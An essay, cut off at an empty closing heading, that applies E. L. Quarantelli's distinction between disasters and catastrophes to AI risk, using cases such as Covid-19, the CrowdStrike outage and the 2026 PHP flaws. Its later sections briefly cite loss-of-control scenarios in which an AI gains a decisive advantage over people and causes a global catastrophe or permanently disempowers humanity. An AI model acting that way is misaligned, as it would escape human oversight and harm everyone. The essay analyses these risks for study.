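# Quarantelli's distinction between disasters and catastrophes, and its use for AI risk

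## What field studies of disasters found, and the six marks of a catastrophe

The American sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1924–2017) used "disaster" and "catastrophe" for different kinds of event, whereas in everyday English a catastrophe is a very bad disaster. In his usage, a disaster damages part of a community, and most local institutions keep working while a lot of help arrives from elsewhere. A catastrophe hits most of a community at once, along with its usual responders and the neighbouring towns that would normally send help.

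Quarantelli's distinction bears on who would be left to help if an AI-driven event struck everywhere at once. Researchers who study the worst outcomes mostly sort them by the amount of harm. A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to humanity worldwide, and some researchers set the threshold at the death of about 10% of the population. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Neither definition covers who can still respond, which is the subject of Quarantelli's distinction. He drew it from hurricanes, earthquakes and floods, so anything it implies about AI is an inference.

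### Fieldwork and the word "disaster"

Social scientists began to study disasters systematically in the United States around 1950, with military funding. Officials in the early Cold War wanted to know how civilians would behave under attack, and they seem to have expected panic, aggression or paralysis, as Peek, Wachtendorf and Meyer (2021) recount in *Sociology of Disasters*. Researchers studied tornadoes, fires and plane crashes as substitutes for wartime attacks. Quarantelli worked with one of the first teams, at the University of Chicago, and in 1963 founded the Disaster Research Center with Russell Dynes and Eugene Haas. The centre is known for quick-response studies, in which researchers travel to the site within days or weeks, interview victims and officials, observe the work and collect documents that would soon be lost. It has completed about 700 of these, according to its obituary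 *Enrico L. Quarantelli, 1924-2017*. Quarantelli was still doing fieldwork at 76, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The Chicago team also produced the definition of disaster that the field used for decades, named after Charles Fritz, who first wrote it. It defines a disaster as an event, concentrated in time and space, that harms a society or part of it physically and disrupts it socially, so that some or all of its essential functions are impaired. By the 1970s researchers had started to modify or replace this definition. *The Characteristics of Catastrophes and Their Social Evolution* (Barnshaw, Letukas and Quarantelli, 2008) discusses one complaint, that the word "disaster" covered too much. It applied both to a tornado that hits one neighbourhood and to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which struck hundreds of communities in at least a dozen countries. Quarantelli's distinction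 roughly separates events that impair some of a society's essential functions from events that impair all of them.

### From emergency to disaster

Quarantelli's distinction between disasters and catastrophes had a precedent in the distinction between routine emergencies and disasters. Early fieldworkers sometimes heard that a disaster was just a very large traffic accident. Quarantelli answered that organisations in a disaster face at least four changes that a routine emergency does not bring. *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, an essay he published on the Social Science Research Council's website in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, gives the fullest version of his argument.

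The most visible change is the arrival of many unfamiliar organisations. Joseph Scanlon, a Canadian researcher, studied a big plant fire in Canada where 348 of them appeared, including 31 fire departments, 27 federal bodies and at least 52 private-sector participants. An earlier paper, *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena* (Quarantelli, 2000), gave the total as 346, but the categories it lists add up to only 209, so the total is best given as "about 350". In *Not Just a Big Fire*, Scanlon and Prawzick (1991) counted over 310 groups and agencies at a tyre fire in Hagersville, Ontario, which may be the same fire.

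Organisations also lose some of their freedom, since bodies that do not exist in normal times may monitor them and give them orders. Their standards of performance change too. Hospitals give each patient less care than usual and work to spread casualties across the available facilities. Government agencies cross the usual boundary between public and private by requisitioning private goods, equipment and staff, often without due process.

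The crowd at the fire is a case of what disaster researchers call convergence, the movement of people, goods, organisations and messages towards a stricken place. Fritz and Mathewson described it in 1957. *Rebel Food…Renegade Supplies* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2002) applied their scheme for classifying the people who converge to New York after the attack on the World Trade Center, where researchers logged more than 750 hours of observation. Those people included residents going home, anxious relatives, and others who came to help, to look or to make money. Kendra and Wachtendorf added another group, the supporters who stood with flags and banners to cheer the rescue workers. Volunteers arrived from across the country, many with no skill that anyone could use then. A steakhouse chain set up a barbecue near the ruins, which offended some of the firefighters. "Rebel food" became the slang for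 meals that turned up outside any plan.

Holguin-Veras, Perez and colleagues note that researchers have found convergence in almost all extreme events. Quarantelli's argument uses convergence as its baseline. In an ordinary disaster, so much help arrives that managing it becomes a separate problem.

### The six marks

The oldest of three versions of the list of marks is in Quarantelli's *Disasters and Catastrophes* (1993). He rearranged the list in 2000 and lengthened it in 2006.

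| In a catastrophe | 1993 | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the built community suffers heavy damage | yes | yes | yes |
| Emergency organisations lose their own bases | a separate mark | part of the mark above | part of the mark above |
| Local officials cannot do their usual work | yes | yes | yes |
| Nearby communities cannot help | only that the event hits them too | yes | yes |
| Most everyday functions stop together | yes | yes | yes |
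| The mass media behave differently | no | no | yes |
| National politics comes in | no | no | yes |

The main example of heavy damage to a whole community is St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, where Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of homes in 1989. People who lose a home in a disaster usually move in with relatives or friends nearby, but on St. Croix most of those relatives and friends had lost their homes too. Quarantelli contrasts this with the 1985 Mexico City earthquake. It killed thousands of people, but the death toll is not one of his six marks, and he counts the earthquake as a major disaster, not a catastrophe. The city lost under 2% of its housing. In a survey by the Disaster Research Center, 4.9% of residents reported great damage to the building they lived in, and those who had to leave found beds elsewhere in the metropolitan area.

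In the 2000 paper, Quarantelli generalized from the contrast that what matters is the loss relative to the total base. Losing fifty homes may not even be a disaster for a metropolis, but it would be catastrophic for a small village. The classification therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. Suppose a village loses all 50 of its homes, and the district around it has 20,000. The district has lost only 0.25% of its homes and can probably rebuild the village. For a worldwide event, the base is the world, and there is no larger unit to absorb the loss.

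Damage to a community includes damage to the facilities its responders use. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew wrecked many of the buildings in southern Florida that housed police, fire and welfare services and local medical centres. A building can also count as lost while it is still standing, if nobody can work in it. When Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans in 2005, most of the city's high-rise buildings were structurally almost intact but unusable, because water filled the basements and ground floors and the power was out.

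Local officials cannot do their usual jobs, and this may last well into the recovery. The 2004 tsunami killed nearly all the medical personnel in some Indonesian towns. After Hurricane Andrew, many social workers in Florida and their clients had no way to reach each other. Quarantelli distinguishes ability from motive, since people may badly want to do their work but have nowhere to do it.

Later research mostly supports Quarantelli on motive. Trainor and Barsky (2011), in *Reporting for Duty?*, reviewed over a hundred studies and reports on whether emergency workers turn up. Predictions based on surveys about hypothetical events are that 20% to 68% would be unwilling or unable to work, but studies of real events find that very few desert. The only notable exception they found was the New Orleans police during Katrina, and even there desertion seems to have been less common than Quarantelli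 thought. He passed on anecdotal reports that only about two-thirds of officers came in and stayed on duty. Trainor and Barsky write that 240 of 1,450 officers reportedly never showed up, of whom the department fired 51 for abandoning their posts. Depending on the figure used, that is 3% to 16% of a force that already had low morale and chronic understaffing.

Nearby communities cannot help because the same event has hit them. The small cities of southern Mississippi could ordinarily have expected aid from New Orleans, the area's one big city. Quarantelli also mentions typhoons in the Philippines and the districts around Chernobyl, and in the 2000 paper he mentions Hurricane Mitch, which hit several Central American countries.

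In a catastrophe, most everyday functions stop at the same time: work, school, worship, recreation, electricity, water, post, telephones and transport. That leaves far more to restore afterwards. In southern Dade County, Hurricane Andrew destroyed or seriously damaged more than half the homes, along with much else. In 2000 Quarantelli also cited the town of Xenia, where a tornado destroyed 39.1% of homes and severely damaged another 19.1%, and regular community life mostly stopped for days. His counterexample is the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles, after which 12,000 people went to the races as usual that same afternoon.

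The two marks that Quarantelli added in 2006 concern the country beyond the stricken area. One is that national media cover a catastrophe more heavily and for longer, partly because local outlets are down. Reporters leave the official command post for the street, broadcasters check stories less, and rumours spread. *Metaphors Matter*, a study of the coverage of Katrina, found that the media's framing of victims greatly exaggerated looting and lawlessness. Peek and colleagues write that, because of this exaggeration, officials told emergency responders to police the people they were supposed to be rescuing, searches stalled, and people died in the delay.

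A symbolic appearance by national leaders is often enough even in a very large disaster, but it was not enough after Katrina. The storm brought divisions of race and class into the open and exposed the weak position of the federal emergency agency, FEMA, inside the Department of Homeland Security. Quarantelli treats this political mark as a result of the other five. Both marks added in 2006 depend on a wider society that can still broadcast, watch and argue, so they are less useful than the older marks for thinking about an event that leaves no part of society unaffected.

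### Outside aid still arrives

Quarantelli wrote that in a catastrophe *nearby* communities cannot contribute aid and instead compete for whatever arrives, so it is spread unequally across many places. In a disaster, aid usually converges on one place. A common summary of his argument is that outside aid cannot converge in a catastrophe, but he did not go that far.

In a catastrophe, people from elsewhere may have to take over many of the leadership roles because local officials are dead, injured or cut off. Friction between locals and outsiders, an occasional nuisance in disasters, can then become a major problem. In the SSRC essay, Quarantelli expected such clashes in New Orleans.

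In all the catastrophes from which Quarantelli drew his marks, places outside the affected area still functioned. His account of who takes charge depends on this, so it matters a good deal for the question about AI. Katrina disabled a stretch of the Gulf Coast, but the rest of the United States could still send troops, money and managers. St. Croix could draw on help from the mainland, and even Mitch, which crossed borders, left most of the world untouched.

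### What people do

Quarantelli thought that, around the time of impact, individuals react to a catastrophe much as they do to a disaster, and generally well. They very rarely panic, households evacuate together, and neighbours help one another. After the earthquakes in Armenia and in Kobe, Japan, survivors on the spot did most of the search and rescue. The differences appear in organisations and in society as a whole. Agencies take longer to work out what has happened, pass each other less accurate information, and find it much harder to coordinate.

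Quarantelli's account of looting changed over time. In 2000 he called antisocial behaviour such as looting "as rare in catastrophes as it is in disasters". By 2006 he granted that looting had occurred in Katrina, but described it as atypical for disasters and added that a catastrophic situation is only one of the conditions that mass looting requires. This weaker claim allows for mass looting in some catastrophes. He still held that helpful behaviour was by far the norm, as he had in an earlier encyclopedia entry, *Looting and antisocial behavior in disasters*, where he wrote that disaster unleashes altruism more than crime.

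The weaker claim also fits St. Croix better. He told the magazine Reason that looting there after Hugo followed the pattern of a riot, because people did it openly, with social support, and targeted particular kinds of shop. So St. Croix, his best example of a catastrophe, was already an exception to the rule he stated in 2000.

The amount of looting after Katrina is hard to establish. In *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina*, Barsky, Trainor and Torres (2006) report 64 interviews from a field trip to Louisiana in late September 2005. A police officer at an improvised jail in New Orleans estimated that 75% of the cases involved people taking things they needed to stay alive. An evacuee believed that 80% of looters took luxuries. The jail had recorded 237 arrests by September 28, which Barsky and colleagues read as a fall from the 48.7 thefts and burglaries a day in the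 city's 2004 statistics. The comparison is weak because it sets arrests against reported crimes, and because most residents had left the city. Barsky and colleagues also warn that disasters disrupt record-keeping. Their evidence of mutual help is more useful. Many interviewees described people going out of their way to help one another, and some of those who took goods shared them.

The favourable picture of how individuals behave in disasters is based largely on American cases and on the first days or weeks after impact. Peek and colleagues describe how researchers came to criticise their field's "good news" frame as later studies found violence against women, discrimination against minorities and deeper economic inequality after disasters. The length of an event probably matters too. Some groups turned to destructive behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Savitt and Montano (2026)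 suggest in *Not All Disasters Are Disasters* that a short event such as a tornado ends before such behaviour can become widespread.

### How far the marks hold

The evidence for the six marks is thinner than the confident list suggests. Quarantelli had done decades of fieldwork, but these papers use cases as illustrations. He did not take a set of events and check which marks occurred together. He also did not say how much damage makes a disaster a catastrophe. His examples of catastrophe include Xenia, with 58% of its homes destroyed or severely damaged, and St. Croix, with over 90%, while Mexico City, with under 2%, is an example of disaster. He gave no threshold between 2% and 58%. He wrote about Katrina before any systematic study existed, and said that parts of his account were educated guesses. The essay also dates the Messina earthquake to 1906 instead of 1908 and the Tangshan earthquake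 to 1986 instead of 1976, which Quarantelli had right in 1993, but neither error affects the argument.

In one later study, *Catastrophe Characteristics and their Impact on Critical Supply Chains*, Wachtendorf, Brown and Holguin-Veras (2013) set out to test the list. They interviewed key people in the organisations that handled relief supplies after Katrina, and asked whether the six marks had created problems peculiar to a catastrophe. They concluded that the marks had shaped the supply problem, and proposed a seventh, the long-term departure of large numbers of people. This gives the list some support, but a test on a different catastrophe would give more, because Quarantelli had already used Katrina as his textbook case.

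Peek and colleagues have no doubt that the COVID-19 pandemic was a catastrophe, despite negligible damage to buildings. They treat emergency, disaster and catastrophe as ideal types, so an event need not show every feature of its category. Savitt and Montano examined the American response in more detail and found that the pandemic fits the catastrophe category best, but not neatly, because housing and infrastructure survived, local leadership largely remained in place, and the response went on for years. They would either widen the category or add a new one. Treating the categories as ideal types avoids that choice, but without a rule for how many marks an event needs, almost any very large crisis could qualify as a catastrophe.

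The pandemic disrupted outside aid more than any of Quarantelli's cases had. For the first time, every state and local emergency management agency in the United States was responding at once. Help normally comes from communities that the event has spared, but the pandemic spared none, so the usual influx of help never came. States had to guard their own supplies. Maryland's governor, for example, deployed the National Guard to protect the state's medical supplies for fear that the federal government would take them.

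## Case studies of crises that spread through networks

Covid-19 cut off the usual help but destroyed almost no buildings. More than a decade earlier, Quarantelli had written about smaller crises that spread in a similar way and given them a separate name. Many AI scenarios also involve harm that spreads through networks, so these cases may be a better guide to them than hurricanes.

### Trans-system social ruptures

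In *A Heuristic Approach to Future Disasters and Crises*, Quarantelli, Lagadec and Boin use the term "trans-system social rupture" for a crisis that crosses the boundaries between societies and disrupts several social systems. Chernobyl first made some researchers suspect that a new kind of disaster was appearing. Swedish officials, the first to measure the fallout openly, were baffled because they could find no source in their own country.

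The chapter's two main cases are from 2003. One is SARS, a new respiratory disease that came out of southern China and spread quickly because an infected passenger could finish an international flight before falling ill. It killed at least 774 people. In Toronto, the health system virtually closed to all but the most urgent cases, and thousands of people went into quarantine. An official report described poor coordination, inconsistent information and squabbles over who was in charge.

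SoBig.F was a computer virus that spread by email and across Windows networks in August 2003. According to Quarantelli and colleagues, it infected 30% of email users in China, about 20 million people, and three-quarters of the world's email messages. They took these figures from other publications, the second from a newspaper article, so both are best read as rough estimates.

From these and other cases they drew up a dozen characteristics, later cut to six. The list describes a pure type, which real events only approximate:

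1. The crisis crosses national borders. It also crosses from one sector to another, and between private and public organisations.
2. It spreads very fast, and so does news of it, but at the start nobody can tell how or when it will end.
3. It has no clear point of origin at first, and its possible effects are unclear too.
4. The number of actual or potential victims is large and open-ended, whereas most past disasters had geographic limits.
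5. Local communities have no obvious solution. International organisations come in very early, and even the national government may not be a main actor.
6. People improvise a great deal and form short-lived informal networks. Outsiders find these hard to identify, although they often do the crucial work at the height of the crisis.

These characteristics mostly describe how a crisis spreads, while the six marks of a catastrophe describe what it disables. A crisis could therefore be a rupture, a catastrophe, both or neither. The chapter calls Katrina "more a catastrophe than a disaster" but does not discuss how ruptures relate to catastrophes. The fifth characteristic comes closest to addressing who can help, but it means only that the locality cannot take the lead. Help did appear in 2003, when organisations around the world fought SoBig.F separately at first and then began to share information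 informally.

When a crisis spreads through a network, responders have no obvious place to go. During the 1998 ice storm in Canada, 66 municipalities declared emergencies, and many police officers were baffled that "there was no scene". Quarantelli and colleagues put the ice storm and the North American blackout of August 2003 in an in-between class of old hazards that modern society makes worse. The blackout began when three power lines in Ohio touched trees, and it left about 50 million people without electricity. Investigators needed months to work out the exact path of the failure.

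Lagadec and Boin revised the chapter in 2017, the year Quarantelli died. They replaced "trans-system social rupture" with "transboundary crisis", by then the more usual term, and no longer treated the in-between cases as a separate class. They also widened the fifth characteristic, so that the methods of professional institutions may fail as well as those of local communities. They wrote that international organisations must be involved early, whereas the original had described them as typically involved early.

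Both versions warn of catastrophic possibilities from nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics. The revision adds two works on artificial intelligence to the references for that warning but does not discuss AI further. *The Disasters of the 21st Century*, a Disaster Research Center paper that uses the same two cases, draws its future examples especially from biotechnology and from the new social networks that globalization creates.

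### Covid-19

Covid-19 has all or nearly all of the six characteristics of a rupture, and it is also the network crisis that can most plausibly be called a catastrophe. In *Not All Disasters Are Disasters*, Savitt and Montano assessed the American response on the four dimensions that disaster researchers cite most often.

The first dimension is impacts. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in the United States, about one adult in 13 was living with long Covid, and people lost jobs and schooling because of closures. The harm reached individuals, organisations, communities and whole systems, and was very unequally distributed. Savitt and Montano judged these impacts typical of a catastrophe.

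They agreed that some needs came from the virus, such as ventilators and hospital beds, and others from the response, such as childcare once the schools had closed. The second kind of need can arise in any crisis where people shut a system down to protect it.

The pandemic also resembled a catastrophe in its stakeholder involvement, because it drew in every level of government and the states and federal government had to lead more than they would in a disaster. The resemblance is weaker on this criterion, since local leaders mostly stayed in their roles.

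The last dimension is the management approach. Agencies' pandemic plans proved inadequate, and some agencies had no training in the standard command system or would not use it. Much of the response was improvised, as one would expect in a catastrophe. But the pandemic came in waves over several years, so agencies had time between waves to improve their coordination. Savitt and Montano leave open whether they used that time well.

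They also think that classifying the pandemic as a catastrophe early on would probably have improved the response. This is plausible, but they don't test it, and the classification itself would not have increased the supply of ventilators.

SSRC's *Pandemic and Disaster*, an essay from the first months of the pandemic, describes an outpouring of solidarity on an "almost unimaginable scale": people sewed masks, breweries made hand sanitiser, factories switched to testing supplies and donors gave to food banks. This is compatible with the lack of outside aid, because the essay is mostly about people helping within their own communities.

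Researchers disagree about how far older research applies. The essay treats decades of findings on all types of disasters as a guide to the pandemic. Savitt and Montano warn that carrying findings from one category to another is poor science and may endanger the public. Their warning seems right for anything that depends on outside aid, but less so for findings about individual behavior, which Quarantelli thought was similar in disasters and catastrophes.

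Savitt and Montano also suggest that the pandemic may have changed from a consensus event, in which nobody wants more damage, into a conflict event, in which at least one party is trying to make things worse. Quarantelli and colleagues note that terrorists change or delay their attacks in response to countermeasures. Someone also created SoBig.F deliberately. Most of the field studies behind the six marks concern hurricanes and earthquakes, which do not adapt to the response, so these studies are a weaker guide to any AI scenario with an adversary.

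The pandemic left hardly any places unaffected and able to help others. The help that remained came more from systems that still worked, as electricity, telephones and factories largely did. The waves of infection also did not peak everywhere at once.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that made Windows computers crash and fail to restart. There was no attacker. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was much wider than that share suggests because the affected computers included some used by airlines, hospitals, banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centres.

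CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Technicians had to start many of them individually in a recovery mode and delete a file. The company reported that about 97% of its Windows installations were back online by July 25, and about 99% by July 29. Delta Air Lines was among the slowest to recover and cancelled around 7,000 flights over five days.

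The outage was small relative to the total base, which was Quarantelli's measure. Plenty of helpers remained, since over 99% of Windows machines still worked, as did every machine running another operating system. But too few people could get to the broken machines. Volunteers cannot walk into a hospital and restart its computers as readily as they can dig through rubble, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. Convergence is probably less useful in this sort of crisis, even when many people are willing to help.

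### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Far more systems were at risk in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. On October 21, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

AI tools played a large part in uncovering the flaws. A security audit had already found one of them in 2024, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The developers knew of no way to exploit it fully and feared that a fix would break other software, so the work stalled and restarted for months. In 2026 researchers scanned PHP with services from Anthropic and OpenAI, and on August 11 the security firm Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and two security companies found them too.

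The maintainers planned to announce the flaws and the fix together, but rumours spread first. Calif published a demonstration video by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it was deleted. The PHP Foundation brought its disclosure forward by a day. It also accused Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance, of publishing it early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting for it.

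The 70% figure includes every site that uses PHP, so it is an upper limit on the share exposed. The scanning service VirusTotal found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that no longer receive fixes. It did not confirm how many were vulnerable. Researchers at Cisco thought about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

Hundreds of sites went offline while their operators waited for the fix or installed it. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) mentions Nintendo and several governments, and TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* adds Wikipedia and the Internet Archive. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026), the Netherlands suspended DigiD and other online government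 services, and its cyber security centre took down its own website. Responders also lose tools in a catastrophe, but the centre gave up its website temporarily and by choice.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited the flaws on a mass scale. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out. On October 21 the security firm watchTowr was seeing attempts with AI-written tools, none of them successful. Some attacks then succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no mass attacks by October 26. On October 30, Whittaker wrote in *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) that a wave of website hacks had been "largely averted".

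The headline of Ferreira's (2026) *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* describes the exploit as ravaging servers, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks does not settle the question, because the shutdowns and quick patching may have prevented them.

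Dozens of government agencies sent out warnings, and the internet company Cloudflare put temporary protections in place for some customers. But the fix depended on a small team of developers who knew the core of PHP well enough to write it. If that team had been unable to work, most of the others who helped could have done little beyond blocking attacks and switching sites off.

### The six marks in these cases

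The Covid-19 column below mostly follows Savitt and Montano. The other columns are inferences from the accounts above.

| Mark of a catastrophe | SARS in Toronto | SoBig.F | Covid-19 in the US | CrowdStrike | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage to most buildings, including responders' bases | no | no | no | no | no |
| Officials cannot do their usual work | partly | no | partly | partly, for days | briefly, online |
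| Nearby communities cannot help | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Most everyday functions stop | no | no | many did | no | no |
| Heavy, long national media coverage | yes | brief | yes | brief | brief |
| National politics comes in | partly | little | yes | little | little |

None of the cases in the table meets the first mark. If that mark were essential, no crisis that spread purely through networks could be a catastrophe, however many people it harmed. One could replace it with the loss of whatever a community needs to function, such as software or healthy staff. This fits Quarantelli's treatment of the flooded high-rises in New Orleans.

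Only Covid-19 clearly took away the help that neighbours would normally give, because it reached everyone. SoBig.F and the PHP flaws also reached much of the world, but each struck or threatened one kind of system, which people could repair using others. A worldwide crisis therefore removes outside help only if it also disables or fully occupies the people and systems that would do the repairs.

Five cases can support only a rough pattern. The world recovered from all of them, so they cannot show what happens when repair fails. No AI system acting on its own caused any of them. In the PHP case, AI tools helped people find the flaws and write attack code, but people chose the targets and decided what to publish.

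## Classifying AI-driven catastrophes by what they disable

Of the network crises above, only Covid-19 might count as a global catastrophe in the existential-risk sense, depending on the threshold. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, puts its deaths at 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million. An early book by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss, which the pandemic passes on the higher estimates. It falls far short of the threshold of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths.

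### Scales of deaths and lost potential

The 10% figure comes from a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation. Sundaram and Mani call it arbitrary but useful as shorthand. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues instead proposed 25%, combined with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They wanted a category for events without historical precedent, and even the 1918 influenza killed at most about 5.4% of humanity.

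Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk", classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope ranges from personal through local, global and trans-generational to pan-generational. A pan-generational risk affects all or almost all future generations. Severity can be imperceptible, endurable or crushing. A crushing risk causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. A fatal car crash is personal and crushing, while existential risks are pan-generational and crushing.

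Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide AI risks into three ascending levels: individual and local harms, catastrophic risks, and existential risks. They call a risk catastrophic if it would affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow recovery. This threshold is much lower than it looks because it counts people affected, not deaths, and Covid-19 easily meets it. Not all of their examples do, however. Malware that crippled one nation's financial systems would directly affect the required 800 million people only if the nation were China or India. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets an even lower threshold, giving several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of sufficient harm.

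Two definitions in Sundaram and Mani's review come closer to Quarantelli's. Baum and Handoh (2014) defined a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Schoch-Spana and colleagues' 2017 definition covers only biological events and requires a disaster beyond the collective capability of governments and the private sector to control. Such a disaster would also overwhelm the responders. But both definitions treat capacity as a single quantity that is either sufficient or not. Quarantelli's criteria divide it into workplaces, officials, neighbours and everyday services, and a planner needs to know which of these would fail.

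### Sorting by cause and by endpoint

Researchers who classify AI-driven events often start from the cause. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) lists several dozen scenarios that end in human extinction or the end of civilization, and sorts them by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the damage. For example, it puts an accident in critical infrastructure under today's narrow AI and human error, and AI-aided bioterrorism under narrow AI and human malice. The scheme is meant to guide prevention. The AI's power indicates roughly how much time remains to prepare, and the agent indicates whether to aim the preparations at scientists, states, society or the AI itself. Since every scenario on the list ends in extinction or the end of civilization, the scheme does not need a category for who could still help.

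Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025), in *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, cover smaller events. They combine four causes (natural, human, technological and AI) into 14 types of disaster. They also sort disasters as small, medium or "mega" by the population affected and the extent of the impact. In their view, no AI-caused disaster had happened yet, only incidents such as the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Four causes allow 15 combinations, and their table omits the combination of human, technological and AI causes, which would include an attack that used AI to bring down a power grid. The omission is probably an oversight, but it shows the limits of classifying disasters by cause, since people left without power need the same things whichever type the event is assigned to.

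Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, sort by endpoint instead. They separate three outcomes that people often run together:

- **Extinction:** no living humans remain.
- **Irreversible collapse:** people survive, but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
- **Permanent disempowerment:** people may be numerous and prosperous, but have lost all meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic way of getting it back.

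They argue that deaths alone cannot measure existential severity. A healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of an event with an enormous death toll might still be able to rebuild. They also keep the chance of a global catastrophe apart from the chance of recovering from it. In slightly simplified notation:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Here C is a civilization-scale catastrophe involving AI, E is any of the three endpoints, and Q is the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates, but invented numbers show how much Q matters. If P(C) is 10% and Q is 90%, the first term is 1%. If Q falls to 60%, the term rises to 4%, even though C is no more likely. Quarantelli's marks are relevant to Q because they describe what people would have left to work with. They are much less relevant to the last term, which covers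 slow disempowerment without such a catastrophe.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Existential-risk researchers have already borrowed from disaster studies. Beard and Torres describe a third wave of their field that grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The clearest import is the formula that Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, adapted:

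Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between the hazard and that weakness. An earthquake endangers a town only if the town is in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings or institutions can fail in a quake of that size (vulnerability). For an attack on a power grid, the hazard is the attack, the vulnerability might be a centralised grid built from identical parts, and the exposure is whatever connects the attacker to those parts.

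Because the terms multiply, removing any one of them removes the risk, so people can reduce a risk without changing the hazard. These quantities have no established units, so the formula is more a checklist than a calculation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for a few hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable, the other two terms hardly matter.

Their main objection is that the field concentrates on hazards. They point out that Bostrom's grid classifies risks only by impact and scope, so it does little to distinguish the risks in its worst corner. They divide vulnerabilities into those that come with being human and those that come from omission, negligence or intention. The lack of effective global crisis management is an omission. Design flaws in widely used computer chips are an example of negligence. An intelligence service creates a vulnerability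 intentionally when it secretly keeps a software hole open in the hope of using it against a rival.

Part of Quarantelli's concern fits under vulnerability, since the list of vulnerabilities includes missing crisis management. But vulnerability describes a society before the event, whereas Quarantelli identifies a catastrophe by the society's condition afterwards. A city can have an excellent fire service and lose it in the first hour. The UN definition of disaster that Pouresmaeil and colleagues quote fits his concern a little better, because it includes capacity alongside exposure and vulnerability.

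Another scheme in Sundaram and Mani's review, by Shahar Avin and colleagues (2018), is closer still. It classifies risks by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads worldwide, and why prevention or mitigation did not work. In their asteroid example, nobody can deflect the asteroid, dust spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, and the food system fails. The scheme identifies what breaks, but not who can still repair it. No published work seems to apply Quarantelli's criteria by name to AI or to existential risk.

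### The six marks in four AI scenarios

The table below applies the marks to four scenarios from this literature. The ratings are inferences, and the scenarios' sources do not use the marks.

The grid attack and the pandemic both come from Grey and Segerie's list of ways to misuse AI. Suppose the attack leaves one large region without power for weeks, and the pathogen spreads worldwide while power and communications mostly keep working, as they did during Covid-19.

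For loss of control, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes an AI that improves itself until it is far more capable than people, gains a decisive advantage over them, and uses that advantage to cause a global catastrophe. The slow scenario comes from *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts the usual picture of one decisive event with harm that accumulates. Grey and Segerie's examples of such harm include concentrated power, dependence on AI, and the loss of shared facts.

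| Mark of a catastrophe | Grid attack, one region | Worldwide pandemic | Loss of control | Slow erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy damage to most buildings, including responders' bases | little damage, but many unusable | no | depends on what the AI does | no |
| Officials cannot do their usual work | mostly | partly, through illness and overload | probably | increasingly, though they stay in office |
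| Nearby communities cannot help | yes, but distant ones can | yes, almost everywhere | probably, everywhere | yes, if it happens everywhere |
| Most everyday functions stop together | yes | many do | depends on what the AI does | no |
| Heavy, long national media coverage | yes | yes | only if the media still work | no single event to cover |
| National politics comes in | yes | yes | yes, perhaps without effect | politics is part of what erodes |

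The grid attack is closest to Quarantelli's own cases because the rest of the country can still send generators, fuel and engineers. The pandemic disrupts everyday services less than the grid attack does, but disrupts outside aid more. Much of the loss-of-control column is conditional because the 2016 model is "intentionally mute" on what counts as a major global catastrophe, with one exception discussed below.

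### Where the two ways of sorting disagree

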